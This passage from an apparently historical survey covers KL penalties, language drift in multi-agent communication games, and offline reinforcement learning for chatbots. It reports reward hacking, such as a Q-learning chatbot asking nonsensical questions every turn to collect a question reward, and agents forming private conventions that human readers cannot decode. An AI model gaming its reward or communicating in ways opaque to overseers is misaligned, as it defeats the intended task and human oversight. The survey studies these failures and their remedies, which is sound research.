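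The divergence occurred in a training arrangement that the group abandoned. News reports in 2017 presented the experiment as chatbots that had invented their own language, but nothing in the paper shows that the divergent text worked as a language, with words that reliably stood for things. The agents in the published results negotiated with people in English, and few of those people seemed to realise that they were dealing with a machine. In the imitation model's conversations with itself, 76% of messages were copies of sentences in the training data, and nearly all the new ones were fluent.

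*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024), which returned to the same negotiation task with newer models, cites Lewis and colleagues for the finding that agents can drift from human language even when they start with it. That is a fair reading, but Lewis and colleagues never measured the drift that led them to hold the partner agent fixed.

### A KL penalty toward a model of captions

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used a KL penalty toward a model of human text. Their agents played a referential game, a type of game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees a photograph and writes a message, and a receiver must pick that photograph out of 128. Both agents started from random weights and trained with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which passes an approximate gradient from the receiver back through the sender's words.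 Their messages were strings of arbitrary symbols. In the paper's examples, the symbol 5747 at the start of a message indicated an animal, and the prefix 5747 5747 7125 indicated a type of bear.

To make the messages more like English, Havrylov and Titov trained a separate language model $p$ on captions and penalised $\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid t),p)$, where $\pi(\cdot\mid t)$ is the sender's distribution over messages for photograph $t$. This is the full KL penalty, in the same direction as in KL control. They noted that it favours both messages with high probability under the language model and high entropy in the sender's distribution. They related it to variational autoencoders, generative models that keep a hidden code close to a fixed prior, but cited neither the control theorists nor Sequence Tutor.

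The penalty had a different job from the one in Sequence Tutor. Since the sender had no pretraining, there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. The prior also had no access to the photograph, which changes what the penalty discourages. Averaged over photographs, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid t),p)\big]=I(t;m)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi,p)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the sender's distribution of messages averaged over all photographs, and $I(t;m)$ is the mutual information, the average number of nats that a message $m$ reveals about the photograph. The second part makes the messages as a whole resemble captions. The first part penalizes the sender for being informative, which the game requires, since picking one photograph out of 128 can take up to $\log128$, or 4.85 nats.

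With the penalty, the agents succeeded in 52.51% of games, against 95.65% without it. Havrylov and Titov also trained a receiver on human captions, and it too succeeded in 52.51% of games. The exact match is presumably a coincidence, but the result suggests that the penalised messages were about as informative as ordinary captions. A higher score is possible in English, because the people who wrote the captions did not know which other photographs the receiver would see.

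Havrylov and Titov also measured how much the receiver's confidence in the right photograph fell when the most important word was missing. It fell by 0.287 for human captions, 0.258 for the penalised messages and 0.193 for the unpenalised ones, so the penalised language, like English, relied more on individual content words than the unpenalised one did. But they warned that these words need not keep their English meanings, so "red" might refer to something else.

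They therefore tried training the sender to reproduce human captions for a quarter of the photographs while it played the game with the rest. Its captions scored 0.195 on BLEU-4, the same as those of a sender trained on captions alone, so adding the game neither worsened nor improved them.

### Translating through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which drift is easy to measure. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. Each starts as a translation model pretrained on transcripts of TED talks. They then train together on 30,000 image captions that exist in all three languages, but never see the English versions. The second agent learns by maximum likelihood to produce the correct German. The first learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log probability that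 the second gives to the correct German.

Lee and colleagues measured task success by the BLEU score of the German translation, and drift by the BLEU score of the English message against the human English caption. They had to limit the English message to the length of the French sentence, because the first agent otherwise kept repeating tokens. They then tested two additions to the reward. One was the log probability of the message under a separate English language model. The other, which they call visual grounding, came from a pretrained model that matches captions to images, and was higher when the message fitted the image that the French caption described.

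| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent fixed, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and language model (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task and language model (MS COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task and language model (Flickr30k captions) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
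| Task and language model (all three) | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Task, images and language model (Wikipedia text) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task, images and language model (MS COCO captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Task, images and language model (Flickr30k captions) | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| Task, images and language model (all three) | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training on the task reward alone more than halved the English score. Given a sentence about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent left the man out of its message and ended it with "table table table table", yet the second agent still produced the German word for "man". One pair of agents used "punk" to mean "child". The word "punk" appeared 15 times in the messages for the 35 test sentences whose human English version contained "child", although no training text connected the two words.

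The drift brought little benefit. Training only the second agent, which left the English unchanged, produced 6.1 of the 8.2 points gained in German. Agents with a language-model reward also translated into German better than agents free to drift. In Havrylov and Titov's game, by contrast, resembling English lowered the agents' success rate by more than 40 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggested that their additional rewards helped by narrowing the range of messages the agents had to search.

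The language-model reward accounted for most of the improvement, and the images added between 1.1 and 2.0 points of English BLEU. This gain is small, since repeated runs of the same method typically differed by about a point. The paper reports a statistically significant difference in every case, but the test compared sentences from one run of each method, so it did not measure variation between runs. Still, the images raised BLEU with all four language models.

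The pattern across types of words is better evidence that the images helped with meaning. On the TED data, an agent trained on the task alone produced 38% of the nouns and 17% of the verbs in the human English. The language model alone raised these figures by only one point each and lowered the figure for adjectives from 32% to 21%. Adding the images brought nouns to 43% and verbs to 26%. Word swaps like the "punk" example were also less common with the language model, and Lee and colleagues observed none after adding the images.

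English BLEU is an imperfect measure of drift here because the pretrained agent was not trained on captions. A language model trained on captions could raise the score by making the agent's English more like image captions, even if it did nothing to preserve the English the agent started with. This may partly explain why the caption models did better than the one trained on Wikipedia.

### A log-prior reward from another model

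The reward with the language model was

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{\mathrm{LM}}\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m)$$

where $m$ is the English message and $p_B$ the second agent. The last term is a log-prior reward, since it has no entropy part. It also uses a different prior from the one in Sequence Tutor or REINVENT. A KL penalty toward the agent's own starting point would compare its current translation probabilities with those of a frozen copy, which also reads the French sentence. The language model of Lee and colleagues reads only English. It favours any probable English sentence, whether or not it translates the French.

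However, Lee and colleagues also gave the first agent an entropy bonus, to encourage exploration. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of that bonus and $w$ the total weight of the language-model term in the objective. Together the two terms equal

$$\alpha H(\pi)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}[\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m)]=-w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p_{\mathrm{LM}})+(\alpha-w)H(\pi)$$

This would be a full KL penalty toward the language model if $\alpha=w$, but a smaller $\alpha$ includes only part of the penalty's entropy term. The match is approximate for any $\alpha$, because the bonus raised the entropy of each next token but did not reward a token for leading to more varied continuations. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by grid search and do not report them.

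### Did the missing entropy narrow the vocabulary?

As a side effect, the language-model reward made the agent use common words too often. On the TED data, its vocabulary shrank to 3,819 different tokens, from 4,657 for the pretrained agent, while training on the task alone increased it to 4,933. A log-prior reward without enough entropy could explain the smaller vocabulary, because it favours the most common of several equally useful wordings.

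The evidence for this explanation is weak. The most conspicuous overused tokens were quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models train on but rare in image captions. A full KL penalty toward the same language model would also have encouraged them, so the prior caused their overuse. Adding the images also restored some of the vocabulary, to 4,327 tokens, without adding any entropy to the objective. The number of different words across many messages also doesn't measure the policy's entropy, which depends on how varied the messages are for a single French sentence. A more direct test would compare the agent's word frequencies with those of text sampled from the language model. If the agent used common words even more often than the language model does, missing entropy would be a likely cause.

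Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, came closer to testing the entropy part directly. Using the same translation game, they compared a full KL penalty toward a caption language model with a reward for log probability alone in an appendix. The full penalty made both the German and the English worse than no penalty did, at every weight they tried, while the log-probability reward improved both. They attributed the full penalty's failure to its entropy part, which they said worsened drift by encouraging exploration.

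This seems to contradict the case for entropy in the sulphur experiment, where the method with a full KL penalty kept the molecules varied and realistic. The difference is probably due to the prior. REINVENT's prior was the policy's own starting point, and its task had no input to translate. A caption model that does not take the French sentence as input can score a caption about something else just as highly, so an entropy term encourages messages that vary regardless of the French. This is the penalty on informative messages in the formula above. If the prior were a frozen copy of the French-to-English translator, extra entropy would mostly produce different translations of the same sentence. Lu and colleagues did not test that version, so their result is evidence only against a full KL penalty toward an unconditional language model.

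### A penalty toward the speaker's own starting point

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, penalised divergence from the pretrained agent. Their referential game used cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. A speaker described one of two similar scenes, and a listener had to choose the right one. The speaker started as a captioning model trained on human descriptions. In most of the experiments, the listener learned along with the speaker, and both received a reward when the listener chose correctly.

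At DeepMind, where all three worked, they distinguished three kinds of drift:

- **Structural drift** is a loss of grammar and fluency. They measured it by the log probability of a message under a general language model.
- **Semantic drift** means that the message no longer describes the target scene correctly. Their measures were the log probability under a captioning model that has the scene as input, and the overlap between the message and human captions.
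- **Pragmatic drift** means that people interpret a message differently from the listener that the speaker trained with. They estimated it by how much better the trained listener did than human listeners.

The table gives the share of correct choices on difficult pairs of scenes, where guessing would score 0.50, and the average log probabilities of the messages.

| Speaker | Trained listener | Human listeners | Log probability, language model | Log probability, given the scene |
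|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| No pretraining, reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned without KL term | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Fine-tuned with KL term | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Reward and captioning loss, weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 | −19.67 |
| Reward and captioning loss, weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 | −10.64 |
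| Reranker, product of experts | 0.91 | 0.78 | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 | −8.59 |

Fine-tuning on the reward alone made the speaker's English degenerate. For a scene with a tent, the speaker wrote "it is camping" and then repeated "camping" to the end of the message. The KL term prevented this collapse and reduced both structural and semantic drift, but it lowered the success rate with the trained listener by three percentage points. Human listeners had a success rate of 0.69 with this speaker and 0.62 with the one trained without the KL term. With 400 judgments per speaker, that difference is about twice its standard error.

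But people understood the captioning model better before any reward training, at 0.78, so the KL term limited the damage without making the fine-tuning worthwhile. One reason may be that the fine-tuned speaker received only the target scene as input, although its reward also depended on the other scene. It could learn which details are useful in general, but could not choose the one that distinguished a particular pair.

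Lazaridou and colleagues cite Havrylov and Titov as the source of the KL term, but the two penalties use different priors. Havrylov and Titov's sender had no pretraining, and its prior was a language model with no access to the image. Lazaridou and colleagues used the speaker's own pretrained distribution, which depends on the scene. They do not say in which order the KL term takes the two distributions. They also mention the work of Ziegler and colleagues as an example of learning directly from human rewards.

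They proposed leaving the captioning model unchanged. It generates 20 captions for the target scene, and a separate reranker, trained on the reward, chooses among them. The product-of-experts version multiplies a learned score by the caption's probability under the captioning model, so its policy has the form of a tilted distribution over the 20 captions. The noisy-channel version replaces the learned score with the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption.

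Choosing from 20 samples also limits how far the speaker can move from the distribution that produced them. No caption can become more than 20 times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the KL divergence from it cannot exceed $\log20$, or about 3.0 nats. A KL penalty discourages divergence without setting a fixed limit.

With human listeners, the noisy-channel reranker reached 0.86, significantly better than the captioning model. The reranker also had the other scene as input, which the fine-tuned speaker did not, so this result does not show that reranking is better than a KL penalty. Reranking also left some semantic errors. A product-of-experts reranker that ignored the caption probabilities once described a tent as "in the tree", and Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that it sometimes used "tree" to mean the ground. That caption was one of the captioning model's 20 samples,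 and the reranker had learned from the reward to pick it.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy with neither a KL term nor any human data after pretraining. It borrows from iterated learning, a theory about how languages become more regular as each generation learns from the one before. In their version, seeded iterated learning, a pretrained student goes through the following cycle many times:

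1. A teacher starts as a copy of the student and trains on the task reward for a few thousand steps.
2. The teacher writes messages for a set of training inputs, always choosing the most probable token.
3. The student learns to imitate these messages for a few hundred steps and becomes the starting point of the next cycle.

A student with little time to learn should pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss the irregular ones that the reward has just introduced. In most cycles, the student's English was indeed more probable under a language model than the teacher's.

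For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained agents with supervised self-play, which combines training on the task with a likelihood loss on the original translation data. The table gives averages over five runs of the translation game, each at the point where its German was best. The third column is the negative log-likelihood of the English under a language model, so lower numbers mean more probable text. The last column is how often a separate model picked the right image out of 20 from the English message.

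| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task and likelihood, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Task and likelihood, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Task and likelihood, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

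Seeded iterated learning got the highest German BLEU and left English BLEU unchanged. It beat a likelihood loss with weight 1 by about one point of German BLEU, but the likelihood loss, a simpler method, did slightly better on English BLEU and on the images. Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. The pretrained agent and the agents trained with either method clearly beat the agent trained on the task alone, but the differences among these three were not statistically significant. Human captions beat all four agents.

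Some of the English the method produced was still very poor, which is consistent with an average BLEU score equal to that of a weak translator. For a caption about a man climbing a rock wall in a harness, one message was "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained agent's version, "a man named after a rock man", was hardly better as a translation.

Each student starts from the last one, and nothing in the procedure refers back to the original model. As with the repeated policy updates of Rawlik and colleagues, many small changes could add up to a large one. Lu and colleagues tried returning each student to the pretrained weights, but progress on the task soon stalled. They cite a theoretical result that iterated learning can stay near its starting language if every student stays close to its teacher and sees enough examples. They note that this result assumes ideal learners, which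 neural networks may not be. The method protects the language only while it is running. When they stopped the cycles early and continued with ordinary reward training, the English began to deteriorate at once.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found weaknesses in both methods. In runs of 200,000 steps, the English produced under supervised self-play held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. A larger weight on the likelihood loss delayed the collapse but made the German worse. At about the time of the collapse, the gradients of the two losses began to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspected that the gradients conflicted because the likelihood loss used TED talks while the task used image captions, an explanation that is consistent with the timing but not proved by it.

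Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it gave human translations a much lower probability than supervised self-play did. Its own output was highly probable under a language model. A policy that had kept only the most typical part of human language would produce both results, because writing likely sentences is much easier than assigning high probability to all human sentences.

The combined method adds the likelihood loss to the teacher's training and leaves the student's imitation phase unchanged. It avoided the late collapse and ended with the highest English BLEU of the methods compared, while its German was about as good as the others'. It assigned human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. Training for 200,000 steps took 24 hours, compared with 18 for seeded iterated learning. When Lu and colleagues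 instead mixed human text into the teacher's messages, the results depended heavily on the proportions and never matched the combined method.

### Fluent sentences with a different meaning

A KL penalty may not prevent misleading messages, because a message can be probable under the prior and still mislead its reader. How much the penalty protects against this depends on the prior's input. Suppose captions mention red and blue equally often, and a speaker swaps the two words. A language model without access to the image assigns the swapped messages the same probability as the correct ones, so the penalty is the same. A captioning model, which takes the image as input, might give "red" a probability of 0.95 for a red ball and "blue" 0.05. If the speaker reverses these probabilities, the divergence is $0.9\log19$, or 2.65 nats.

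Even a prior with access to the image does little to prevent drift if the speaker can choose between true descriptions. If two captions are correct and equally likely, always using one of them adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, as with the two replies in the first section. The speaker and listener can give that choice any meaning, such as that the target is the darker of the two images, and a human reader would have no way of knowing it.

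Lazaridou and colleagues tested for such private conventions by letting a speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. They then let the reward change more and more parts of the two agents.

| Parts trained on the reward | Trained listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
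| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

People found the agents harder to understand as the agents got better at understanding each other. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the trained listener still picked the right one. The drop among human listeners was modest, about twice its standard error if each figure again rests on 400 judgments. A stronger penalty for departing from human captions could not have prevented it, because the speaker already used only human captions.

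Lazaridou and colleagues got better results with a different listener, which they trained on human captions chosen to tell the two scenes apart. They kept it fixed while the speaker learned, much as Lewis and colleagues had fixed their negotiating partner. With this listener providing the reward, the speaker with the KL term improved its score with people from 0.69 to 0.75. The product-of-experts reranker without caption probabilities scored 0.93 with the fixed listener but only 0.86 with people, so even a fixed listener rewarded some messages that people did not understand.

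## Dialogue models trained offline on human conversations, 2019 to 2020

Most of the agents rewarded for task success practised on other networks, because people could not hold enough conversations to train them. Jaques returned to KL control in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), written with Asma Ghandeharioun and six others, mostly at MIT. They trained chatbots on real people's reactions, using a fixed record of past conversations. They used the KL penalty to preserve what the network had already learned, as Sequence Tutor had done with a network trained on songs, and also to keep the policy close to the kind of replies in the record.

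Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed record, without trying new actions. The group chose it for safety. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot within a day of its release because it had picked up offensive language from the public. Researchers can remove abuse from a fixed record before training, and can test the new policy before anyone else talks to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists earlier dialogue systems trained this way to book flights and find restaurants. The flight-booking system, from 2008, already used supervised learning to keep its conversations close to the recorded ones. But these systems chose among a limited set of actions, while the MIT chatbots had to choose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

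### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed record

Q-learning can learn from another policy's choices, but learning only from a record of old conversations is difficult because the learning target includes the highest estimated value among all possible next words. For almost every partial conversation, the record contains a single next word and no evidence about the other 19,999. The network still estimates a value for each of them, and the target uses the highest estimate, which may have no data behind it.

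Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on a simulated robot that learns to hop. In one test, two agents trained at the same time on the same million steps of experience, but only one controlled the robot. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and only its value estimates were unstable. In another test, an agent trained on data from a trained expert. It soon preferred actions that the expert never took, because it had overestimated their value.

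An agent that can interact with its environment will try an action whose value it has overestimated, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. Overestimation can even help it explore. An agent trained offline can't try the action, so the error remains.

A larger vocabulary makes things worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) cites a formula by Thrun and Schwartz for errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $m$ actions and a discount of $\gamma$, the target can be too high by as much as

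$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

on average. This is $0.78\gamma\epsilon$ for eight actions, about as many as in a typical video game, and practically $\gamma\epsilon$ for 20,000. The formula understates the difference if errors have no fixed limit. When they follow a normal distribution and are independent, the highest of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of 20,000 about 4.0.

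### A second job for the KL penalty

The group reused the Sequence Tutor objective, now with a penalty weight of $c=2$, and tried it in two forms. KL-control Q adds $\log p(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the reward for each word and keeps the ordinary Q-learning maximum over actions. KL-control Ψ uses the Ψ-learning rule from Sequence Tutor. Both forms include the entropy part of the penalty.

If the pretrained model gives a sensible next word a probability of 0.09 and an absurd one 0.000005, their log probabilities differ by 9.8. With $c=2$, the network would have to overestimate the absurd word's reward by 19.6 to make the two equally likely. Errors that would decide the choice in plain Q-learning therefore have little effect.

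The soft maximum also reduces the bias from noise. In the earlier example of two worthless actions with noisy estimates, it overvalues the state by 0.22 when the prior probabilities are equal and β = 1, while the ordinary maximum overvalues it by 0.5.

The protection is less direct than the example with the absurd word suggests. Both rules add the log probability only when they update a word in the record. For all other words, the estimate depends on the network's starting weights and on how it generalises. The networks started as copies of the pretrained model, which already ranked words by probability, and this seems to have been enough. A follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), plotted the models' divergence from the prior during training. Models with the penalty stayed closer to the prior throughout, while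 those without it moved away quickly and continued to diverge.

A pretrained model can show which words are realistic, but offline learning requires knowing which words appear in the recorded conversations. The recorded replies came from many chatbots, and a reply that was normal for one of them might be improbable under the single model used as the prior. The 2019 paper therefore also proposed a prior averaged over several models. If a model has weight $w$ in the average, the average gives every word at least $w$ times the probability that model gives it. With ten equally weighted chatbots, the penalty for copying any one of them would be at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, per word. The 2020 paper's method has no averaged prior.

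### Dropout and the batch-constrained baseline

The group also used dropout to counter overestimation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, so repeated passes give slightly different answers, and the spread of these answers is a rough measure of uncertainty. For the target, the group ran five passes and took the lowest estimate, which penalises words whose value estimates are uncertain. The usual remedy, Double Q-learning, chooses the best action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. Its standard deep-network version only partly removes overestimation, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

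For comparison, the group adapted batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had proposed for robots. The text version draws several candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It used the same pretrained model and dropout estimates as the group's own method.

This baseline resembles the reranker of Lazaridou and colleagues, but it chooses among candidates at every word instead of once per caption. With ten candidates, the policy can move up to 2.3 nats from the prior per word, or 46 nats over a 20-word reply, whereas the reranker can move at most 3.0 nats over a whole caption. The baseline's Q-network also has no penalty of its own. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues suggested that the network had drifted so far from the prior that its estimates for ordinary language had become unrealistic, and that it was choosing badly among the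 candidates.

### The 2019 experiment

The record came from an online platform where people could chat with more than 40 chatbots, which the group had trained on film dialogues and casual conversations from Reddit. Ghandeharioun and others had described the platform a little earlier in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), where they argued that people can judge a chatbot properly only by talking to it, not by reading a finished conversation.

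Visitors produced 14,232 recorded exchanges. The group later computed rewards from them, mainly from how users had responded. A network trained on tweets to predict emojis estimated how positive a user's reply was. Another reward measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol". Others measured the length of the conversation or features of the chatbot's own text, such as whether it asked a question. Because the group computed the rewards after the conversations, it could use the same record to train models on many different rewards.

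Ninety Mechanical Turk workers then talked to the trained models and gave 718 ratings. They scored each model from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. The appendix of the 2020 paper repeats the results and adds a row for the pretrained model. Votes are clicks on up and down arrows during the chat. Votes and user reward are standardised so that zero is average.

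| Model | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total | Votes | User reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 3.11 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 18.59 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.58 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 11.91 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.07 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| KL-control Q | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
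| KL-control Ψ | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Both models with the penalty did better than the three baselines. The printed total for Q-learning, 11.91, is probably a misprint, since its five scores add up to 10.92. With a total of 10.92, the dropout estimate made hardly any difference, but with the printed total it appears to have made the results worse.

Without the penalty, the Q-learning model exploited the reward for questions. It asked a question in every turn and made its sentences as long as the system allowed. The questions made little sense, for example "where did you say to me?". The reward was easy to exploit because the version described in 2020 gives half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. The models with the penalty wrote plausible English, although one reply in their sample conversation contains "i'm so excited" twice.

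### Lower ratings than the pretrained model

The pretrained model received better ratings than any model trained from it. Its total of 18.59 is almost four points above the best KL-control model's, and the 95% confidence intervals (about ±1.8 points) do not overlap. In a 2019 footnote, the group reported that the trained models received more reward from users than the pretrained model did but did not improve on its quality ratings.

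This footnote suggests that the penalty limited the damage offline training did to the chatbot, but left it no better to talk to than before. Fine-tuning had the same outcome for human listeners in Lazaridou and colleagues' game. The gain in user reward was also small in the chatbot experiment, and Q-learning with dropout, which had no KL penalty, gained as much as KL-control Ψ. KL control's advantage here was therefore in how the replies read rather than how well it optimised the reward.

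The ratings cannot show whether the penalty helped by keeping the chatbot's English fluent or by limiting extrapolation error. The rules-only model in Sequence Tutor drifted far from its prior even though it could generate melodies and receive rewards for them during training. A chatbot trained by Q-learning might have stopped producing fluent English in the same way. Isolating extrapolation error would require comparing the network's estimates with the rewards its replies actually earned.

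### What the 2020 paper added

For the follow-up, the group collected 46,061 pairs of user input and chatbot reply. They removed profanity, invalid inputs and one-character replies, which left 45,179. They also checked their rewards more carefully, keeping only the eight of about 30 candidates that were higher for replies users had voted up than for those voted down. Conversation length, which they had used as a reward in 2019, failed this test.

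The final reward was a weighted sum of eight measures. Two that discouraged repetition and two that measured similarity between the user's message and the reply had weights of 0.15 each. The other four, for user sentiment, user laughter, the chatbot's own sentiment and its questions, had weights of 0.10 each. A new group of 80 workers gave 600 ratings, this time with a plainer pretrained model as the starting point.

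| Model | Diversity | Total | Votes | User reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 4.05 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 3.22 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning | 1.15 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 1.60 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| KL-control Q | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

KL control again beat the baselines (p < 0.005), and it now also drew clearly more reward from users. The pretrained model was still the best by a wide margin, and this time Jaques and colleagues put it in the main table and discussed the result openly. They concluded that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

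The largest gap was in diversity. All the models trained on the record repeated themselves more than the pretrained model. The group attributes this to the small size of the record, which led the models to settle on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in it. The entropy part of the penalty was supposed to prevent this, but at $c=2$ it was evidently too weak. KL-control Ψ, whose soft maximum also counts the entropy of later words, scored lower on diversity than KL-control Q in both experiments, but the intervals overlap. Neither version had a consistent lead in the total across the two experiments.

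The two experiments give little support for the dropout estimate. According to the text of the 2020 paper, it modestly improved fluency, but in the main experiment fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 when the group added dropout to Q-learning. Fluency improved only in the 2019 data, by 0.10.

### One reward at a time

The group also trained eight KL-control Ψ models on one reward each, and all eight had a higher total rating than the model trained on the weighted sum. The best, with 15.48, was trained only to avoid repeating itself, and its total was statistically indistinguishable from the pretrained model's 16.03. Its reward depended only on the chatbot's text, not on users' reactions. The worst, with 12.05, was trained to express positive sentiment and had a diversity score of 1.88.

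The paper argues that reactions work better than explicit votes, because users found voting tedious and seldom did it. The ratings only partly support this. In the main experiment, the model trained on votes scored 14.53, slightly above those trained on users' sentiment (14.40) and laughter (14.28). With the other pretrained model, training on sentiment scored 15.40, compared with 13.00 for votes and 12.98 for laughter. A fairer test would have used conversations in which people had voted on every reply.

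### Tests where there was no language to preserve

Better evidence for the penalty's second purpose comes from control problems, because fluency plays no part in them. The appendix of the 2020 paper reports tests on CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing upward. The prior was a network trained to imitate the recorded behaviour, so it actually described the data. The group ran each method 50 times on four kinds of recorded data.

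On CartPole, KL control did better than plain Q-learning, imitation, the batch-constrained baseline and the policy that had produced the record. Plain Q-learning failed when the record came only from an expert, as it had with Fujimoto's robot, because that record lacked many actions. These tests weighted the log prior at 0.5 and the entropy part at only 0.1, so the penalty was not an exact KL divergence.

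Results on harder problems were less favourable. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested KL-control Ψ on nine Atari video games, using 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained player. The method often started well and then failed. The failures coincided with value estimates that fell without limit. It performed well in Enduro and Seaquest, the two games where the estimates stayed stable.

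The estimates fell, whereas KL control was meant to stop them from rising too high. The dropout rule may have caused the fall, since it takes the lowest of five estimates at every step and each target builds on later ones. If the rule lowers every estimate by $\delta$, the total error can reach $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This is $\delta$ with the dialogue models' discount of $\gamma=0.5$, but $99\delta$ with the discount of 0.99 used in the Atari tests. Fujimoto and colleagues had kept the dialogue settings of $c=2$ and five dropout passes, and they acknowledged that more tuning might have made the method stable.

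They also disputed the comparison with batch-constrained Q-learning. They called the version in the dialogue paper naïve and wrote their own, which excludes any action less than 0.3 times as probable as the most probable one and picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. This version beat every other method, including KL control, in all nine games, though in most of them it only matched the player that had generated the training data, without that player's random moves. The rule would be strict for text. If the most likely next word had a probability of 0.2, it would exclude every word below 0.06. The 2020 dialogue paper kept the older version as its baseline and thanked Fujimoto for approving it, so neither paper compares the two methods fairly on language.

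### Reactions and comparisons as sources of reward

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward model, a network that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The 2019 dialogue paper contrasts its approach with collecting such feedback through button presses. The dialogue researchers considered explicit ratings unnatural and burdensome, and hoped to learn from what people already do in conversation. OpenAI's researchers, who cited the paper in September 2019, applied the reward-model approach to language.

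The dialogue work and reward models both start from people's responses but turn them into a reward differently. In the dialogue work, researchers decided in advance to reward laughter or positive sentiment and wrote a formula for each. In 2020, users' votes helped select the formulas but could not correct for what a formula left out. A reward model fits its whole scoring function to people's judgments, so it can pick up qualities that nobody thought to list, but researchers have to collect those judgments first.

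The more important difference for training is that a reward model can score any text, so a policy can write new replies and receive a reward for each. A user's laughter is a reward only for the recorded reply that prompted it. No user has reacted to a new reply, so the Q-network has to estimate its value from the recorded conversations.

A reward model removes the need to learn from old replies alone, but it is also a network trained on limited examples, and its scores can be as wrong on unfamiliar text as the Q-network's estimates. The KL penalty has the same formula in both cases. With a reward model, it keeps the policy near the kind of text that people judged to train that model, and researchers can collect new judgments if the policy moves away from such text.

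## OpenAI's language models trained on human preferences, 2019

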